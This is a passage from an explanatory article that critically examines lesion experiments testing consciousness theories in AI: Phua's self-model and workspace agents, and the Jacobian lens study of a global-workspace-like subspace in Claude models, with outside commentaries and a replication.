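8. Pool and shuffle any open-ended answers and have two people score a random sample without the labels. Use a model judge for the rest only if it agrees with them on that criterion.
9. Ask the raters to guess the condition of each answer. If they do better than chance, report that the blinding failed.
10. Reveal the conditions, run the planned analysis and correct for every additional test.
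11. Report all the results, label unplanned analyses as exploratory, and repeat the main test on new prompts or another model.

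## Lesions of self-models and a global workspace, 2025 to 2026

Two recent studies use lesions to test ideas from theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a shared channel of limited capacity that many specialised processes can read. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Both studies concern access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, and neither claims that its systems have experiences. The claim that a network has a workspace or a model of itself is still much broader than the claim that five heads do arithmetic, so it matters more which other explanations the controls rule out.

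### Agents with a built-in self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small networks that contain the parts these theories describe and then lesioned those parts. The networks act as agents in a simulated grid, and they learn by imitating a program that knows the right action at every step. Three of the designs build on one another:

- A recurrent agent carries 64 numbers from one step to the next.
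- A workspace agent also has four memory slots of 16 numbers each and chooses its actions from their contents.
- A self-model agent also has a module that turns 89 numbers, including the recurrent state, a summary of the workspace and the scores of the possible actions, into a vector z. A separate output, the confidence head, uses z to estimate the chance that the agent's decision is right.

In the first experiment, the self-model agent received a noisy cue, classified it as one of two kinds, and output a confidence rating. Phua then replaced z with zeros in 20 trained agents. Phua scored confidence by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

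| | Correct answers | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intact agent | 88.5% | 0.92 |
| Self-model set to zero | 88.2% | 0.50 |

Both halves of the result follow from the agent's wiring and were predictable before training. The confidence head's only input is z, so when z is always zero its output is always the same, about 0.54. Every comparison is then a tie, and the AUROC has to be 0.5, as it was for all 20 agents. The part that chooses actions does not use z in this experiment, so the lesion cannot affect the choices. Phua compares the lesioned agents to people with blindsight, who can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Phua also calls the result a double dissociation, but that would need a second lesion that harmed the task and spared confidence.

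Phua's further controls, called "blind ablations", are more informative. They replaced z with noise or a permuted version of itself (the name is unrelated to blind selection or scoring). The AUROC again fell to about 0.50, so the confidence head needs more than an active input. This does not show that it specifically needs a self-model's content, because a frozen reader cannot use scrambled input, whatever information that input contains.

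Phua also ran a PCA baseline. Although z has 64 numbers, it varied along only about two dimensions, and Phua compared it with principal components of matched dimensionality. The self-model predicted correct decisions better, by 5.1 percent in AUROC. If this comparison starts from the 0.92 in the table, the PCA baseline scored about 0.87 and recovered

(0.87 − 0.50) / (0.92 − 0.50) = 88%

of what the lesion removed. Most of the information that confidence requires would then be available from the principal components. The learned content seems to help, but much less than the drop from 0.92 to 0.50 suggests.

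Phua says this experiment should rule out a random projection, among other alternatives, but reports no such test for confidence. The experiment also does not establish that good calibration requires a self-model. To test that, researchers could train a confidence head that reads the workspace directly and see whether it is as well calibrated.

### Removing the workspace

In the second experiment, the workspace agent had to remember two cues and report them later. The cues could reach it only through the workspace. With all four slots, it reported both cues correctly in 99.5 percent of episodes. This fell to 28.1 percent with two slots and to zero with none.

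The zero again results from the wiring, since an agent without slots never receives the cues. The result for two slots is more interesting because two slots could in principle hold two cues. However, the agents learned the task with four slots and then lost two, so the remaining network had to work with unfamiliar input. Training agents with two slots from the start would show how much of the loss comes from limited capacity.

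Phua describes the effect of the complete lesion as similar to "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts. The evidence comes from five agents, in which a linear decoder could still read the cue almost perfectly from the internal state at a quarter of full capacity, but not when the workspace was gone. But the agents already failed on most episodes at half capacity, so their ability to use the cue had declined well before the abrupt drop in decoding.

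Phua also checked for spurious capability by removing the workspace and leaving the self-model in place, to see whether the self-model would report high confidence regardless of the decision. The AUROC fell to 0.492, from 0.856 calculated the same way with the workspace intact, so the self-model's other inputs are unlikely to produce the calibration. But without the workspace the agent cannot read the cue and can only guess. No monitor could tell which guesses will be right, so any monitor would probably have scored near 0.5.

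### Robustness with the self-model off

In the third experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace slots and measured how much it took to lower each agent's accuracy to 75 percent. The slots' contents had a standard deviation of 1. The workspace agent's accuracy fell to 75 percent at a noise level of about 0.04, and training it with noise did not help. The self-model agent was still above 75 percent at 0.50, the highest level Phua tried.

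Phua tested whether the self-model filters out noise by turning it off and letting the agent choose actions directly from the workspace. The agent remained robust, so the trained network does not need its self-model to withstand noise. The difference in robustness may come from training. Self-model agents received an extra training signal that taught them to predict whether their own decisions would be correct, and this could have changed how they store cues in the workspace. Researchers could test this by giving the same signal to a workspace agent without a self-model. Phua concludes in the abstract that higher-order mechanisms provide "quality control", which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

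In a pilot with five agents per design, Phua replaced the self-model with other bottlenecks of 64 numbers. A learned nonlinear bottleneck performed the task well (87.9 percent) but tolerated noise of only 0.023, so a narrow channel alone does not produce robustness. A linear bottleneck and a random projection performed the task too poorly for their robustness to mean much. Two of the pilot's five self-model agents fell to 75 percent at a noise level of about 0.17, so their robustness is less uniform than the main result implies.

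When researchers build a part into an agent's network, they know where it is and what it connects to, so such agents are useful for testing measures, as the compiled transformers of Miller and colleagues were. Phua found, for example, that a measure of complexity derived from consciousness research was lower in the workspace agent (0.33) than in the recurrent one (0.78), although some researchers would expect a more integrated system to score higher. But these agents cannot show that a brain or a language model contains a self-model or a workspace. A lesion that only confirms how an agent was wired is also not evidence for the theory that inspired the wiring.

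### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that training produced something like a global workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, although nobody designed one into them. Their experiments, most of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, begin with reportability, a property that people use to recognise conscious information in one another.

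The researchers looked for directions that dispose the model to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t changes the final-layer activations at that position and at later positions t′. To a first approximation this relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The team averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts:

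J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The average removes effects that depend on context. For example, a change that raises the score of "spider" by 4 in one text and lowers it by 4 in another contributes nothing. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

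For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the activation's component along "spider" for one along "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the entire activation space rather than a smaller subspace that a researcher could project out. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum, and it never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance.

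Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, assessed the evidence and its interpretation with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, wrote a second commentary. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third and tried to replicate some of the results.

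### Removing the ten most active directions

To lesion the J-space, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position and projected each one out of the activation. They left in place the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the lesion would not delete the word Claude was about to produce. Light, medium and heavy lesions covered different ranges of layers.

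The heavy lesion reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Most predictions of ordinary text changed much less. The predictions that did change tended to depend on something Claude had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. The researchers then tested fourteen tasks.

| Effect of the lesion | Tasks |
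|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Performance well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, translation, sonnets |
| Smaller with written working than without it | School mathematics problems, answered in both ways |

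Gurnee and colleagues also removed random directions at the medium strength. Like a random subspace, this control matches the number of directions but not how active they are, since the removed J-lens vectors were the most active of a very large set. A closer comparison would remove the ten most active directions from an equally large set unrelated to words. The team had made such a set for a different analysis by rotating all the J-lens vectors together at random, which preserved the angles between them.

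The unaffected tasks are better evidence against general damage, because Claude performed them under the same lesion. But they differ from the impaired tasks in answer format as well as in the need for reasoning. In most of the unaffected tasks, Claude chooses from a few options or copies from a passage, while in most of the impaired tasks it must produce the answer itself. Multiple-choice knowledge questions and trivia questions both test memory for facts, yet the lesion harmed performance only on the trivia questions. The lens finds words that Claude is disposed to say later as well as next, and the researchers spared only candidates for the next token from the lesion. The lesion may therefore have removed parts of answers that Claude had already planned, rather than the reasoning behind them.

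Results on the mathematics problems suggest that the need to generate text is not enough to explain the damage. Performance held up better when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though writing out the working requires much more text. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that Claude could write down intermediate results when it could no longer hold them internally.

Performance on the unaffected tasks is evidence that they depend less on the J-space, but they could still use it. The lesion removes only ten J-lens vectors, while about 25 are typically active at once in the middle layers. The lens also has no vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens, and Nanda expects that removing a vector eliminates only a fraction of the concept it stands for.

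Deciding in advance which tasks should fail is a harder problem. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space supports flexible thinking but not automatic processing, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, no lesion could refute the claim, because any task that survived would count as automatic. Researchers can test the claim only if they classify the tasks first. Gurnee and colleagues give one-step recall of facts as an example of an automatic task, so the drop in performance on trivia questions counts as a failed prediction under their classification. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

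### Changing the contents instead of removing them

Two other experiments avoid much of this difficulty because they use the same information in different tasks. In the first, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were much the same for all eight passages.

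In the second, Claude had to track the length of a line. When the researchers changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties, Claude reported a length of 65 characters instead of 46. When asked for the first letter of the number, it gave S instead of F. The same change did not affect where Claude broke the line when it continued the text. Across eleven passages, the lens showed almost no counts during this continuation, although Claude needed the count to break lines correctly.

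General damage cannot easily explain why Claude gives the wrong answer the researchers inserted. These experiments also show that Claude can use the same information in two ways, only one of which depends on the J-lens vectors. They are stronger evidence for the claimed division than the results on the fourteen tasks, though they cover only two kinds of information.

If the J-space is a workspace, many different processes should be able to use its contents. The researchers tested this by swapping one concept for another, such as France for China, in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. They used sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original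 concept had been only weakly present in the lens, so either Claude handles those concepts elsewhere or the lens's directions for them are wrong.

### Which part of a concept Claude reports

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens vectors affect Claude's reports only because they represent concepts, in which case any other representation of the same concept would work as well. They found a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

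Next, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before Claude answered, they replaced its choice with another item from the same category.

| What the researchers exchanged | Trials with the new item among Claude's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

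The new item always came from the same category but was never among Claude's ten likeliest answers, so disrupting the first choice would rarely have been enough to bring it up. The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size. This rules out the possibility that the J-space component worked better because it was a bigger change. However, it also alters the natural balance between the two parts. If the J-space component has 6.5 percent of the squared length, equal scaling strengthens it relative to the remainder by a factor of

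√(93.5/6.5) ≈ 3.8

The 59 and 5 percent figures therefore apply to the two parts at equal strength, not at their strengths in the intact model. In another test, the researchers inserted a concept while Claude read a prompt and asked it whether it detected an inserted thought. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength, so insufficient strength does not explain its failure in this test.

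A more serious concern is that the lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's output, which is also what the test measures, so the J-space component had an advantage from the start. Butlin and colleagues similarly argue that a method that looks for influential directions should be expected to find that many parts of the model respond to J-lens vectors. They still consider the results significant because the method did not guarantee that the same directions would matter for reasoning.

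The test on two-step questions is less vulnerable to this objection because the concept the researchers change is not the word Claude says. For 90 such questions, they again split each concept's vector into a J-space component, which held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent. The remainder had a much larger effect here than in the naming test.

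### The clamping test

The remainder might work by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space. To test this, the researchers exchanged the remainders while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from the intact run. The exchange's success rate then fell from 28 to 6 percent on the two-step questions, and from 5 percent to zero in the naming test. Gong and colleagues used the same approach to stop backup heads from responding to a lesion.

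The clamp makes it less likely that the remainder has an independent route to the answer. But besides blocking the new concept, holding the coordinates fixed may let the original one override the remainder. If the original thought was China, the clamp keeps "China" active in the J-space while the remainder indicates France. The test with inserted thoughts avoids this problem because there is no original thought for the clamp to preserve. The remainder's effect fell nearly to zero there too, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

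Another rival explanation is that the vector for the intermediate concept already contains some of the answer. If the vector for "ant" overlaps with the one for "6", inserting "ant" would also insert "6", and no reasoning would be needed. The researchers found that swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that Claude uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

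### Lesioning the heads that relay the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also lesioned the attention heads that seem to carry J-space contents from one token to another. They used the weights to identify the 1 percent of heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. They set these heads to zero and compared the result with zeroing five random sets of the same size from the same layers.

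Zeroing the selected heads lowered the rate at which Claude reported an inserted thought from 54 to 9 percent. Zeroing the random sets did not lower it, so the number of heads and their layers do not explain the drop. With only five random sets, the rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/6, or 0.17, but the gap is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. On ordinary text, zeroing the selected heads changed 5 percent of Claude's top predictions, and zeroing the random heads changed 2 percent.

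To report an inserted thought, Claude must carry information from the prompt to its answer, and these heads may carry many kinds of information that the researchers did not measure. A set of heads that copied other directions equally well would be a stricter control. The team identified copying heads for several other sets of directions, but none copied their directions as well as the selected heads copied J-lens vectors.

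### Descriptions of experience

One lesion affected how Claude models write about experience. The researchers asked several models to narrate their stream of consciousness, and removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from layers between 38 and 54 percent of the way through the network. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached and mechanical way. A language model made three yes-or-no judgements about each text, which were averaged into an experiential language score. This score fell sharply in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In Haiku 4.5, the text became incoherent before its character changed.

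As a control, the researchers made other changes of the same size to the activations, which left the scores near their normal level. This rules out the explanation that any change that large makes writing more mechanical. However, the researchers did not match the control changes to the lesion for their effect on fluency.

A test with stories partly fills this gap. The lesion lowered the graded quality of stories only slightly but reduced the amount of experiential language in them, so a general loss of writing ability probably doesn't explain the reduction. The lesion had the same effect when the models described someone else's experience, such as that of a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the effect is not specific to the models' descriptions of themselves.

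Neither control excludes the simpler explanation that the lesion removes words for experience. While the intact models narrated, "thinking" was among the ten strongest J-lens tokens at 58 percent of the positions and layers examined, "thoughts" at 23 percent and "feeling" at 17 percent. The lesion would often have removed the directions for these words, which make a model more likely to say them. Text with fewer such words would score lower. Nanda raises this possibility about another of the paper's lesions, where the researchers also judged text that the model had generated. The researchers could test it by removing ten equally active J-lens vectors unrelated to experience, or by removing only the vectors for experiential words.

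The result shows that J-lens directions affect whether models write about experience in rich or mechanical language, but it doesn't establish whether the rich descriptions were accurate.

### A lesion that makes a word harder to avoid

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research and see close parallels with the workspace in the brain. They also point out differences, including that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no loops to keep activity going on its own. At their suggestion, the Anthropic researchers ran further experiments, one of which is a good answer to the objection about vocabulary.

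Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name the implied country in one condition and a different country in the other. The researchers removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept from either the early or the late part of the workspace layers.

- The late lesion made Claude less likely to say "France" in both conditions.
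- The early lesion left naming almost intact, but made Claude fail to avoid "France" about five times as often.

The late lesion helped Claude avoid the word, but the early lesion made Claude worse at avoiding it. Both should have helped if removing the vector only made the word harder to say. Claude apparently needs an early representation of the concept to identify what to avoid, and a late one to say the word. The two lesions also form the stronger kind of double dissociation, which rules out the loss of a single shared resource. The early lesion's result is more informative, because the late lesion may have helped only by suppressing the word.

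Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing whether Claude can link two items across a delay. In the resulting experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last, and the number of words between them varied. In preliminary results, lesioning the J-space harmed prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when there was no gap. A long gap probably makes the task harder, so an equally damaging control lesion is needed to show that the J-space matters for delay in particular.

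### Nanda's replication

Nanda and two collaborators repeated part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, computing the lens from 25 texts instead of 1,000. They regard the core claims as replicated, namely that the model keeps intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. Nanda takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

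The individual results were mixed. Exchanging J-lens vectors had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. Tests of translation and spelling errors worked, but those of poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda says these failures could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. In the two-step questions, exchanging the intermediate concept's vector changed the answer, but exchanging the answer's vector always worked better, so the replication could not rule out that the intermediate concept's vector already contains part of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related.

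The experiments they describe did not include the ten-direction lesion, the fourteen tasks or the split of concept vectors, so the broader claims about what a model loses without its J-space still rest on Anthropic's experiments with its own models. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence in the original paper that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not, but not yet conclusive evidence that these representations form a single connected system. Different representations might become available through separate mechanisms and have little to do with one another.

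Nanda's group also found that on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse without context, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". Removing the directions for these tokens had little effect on whether the model recognised a pun or a poem. Subtracting larger amounts, which pushes the activation along these directions past zero, made the model miss the wordplay more often. For instance, when told that a boiled egg every morning "is hard to beat", it listed the egg's health benefits.

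The researchers chose the prompts because these tokens were active in them, without looking at the effect of changing the tokens. They also increased the strength separately for each direction they compared, to the largest value that kept the text coherent. This makes it less likely that the tokens' greater effect came from general damage, although Nanda calls the results preliminary. The simple lesion may have failed because the model does not normally need these directions, or because removing them left enough of the concept elsewhere for the model to use. The stronger subtraction cannot show which explanation is right, because it adds a signal that the intact model may never produce.
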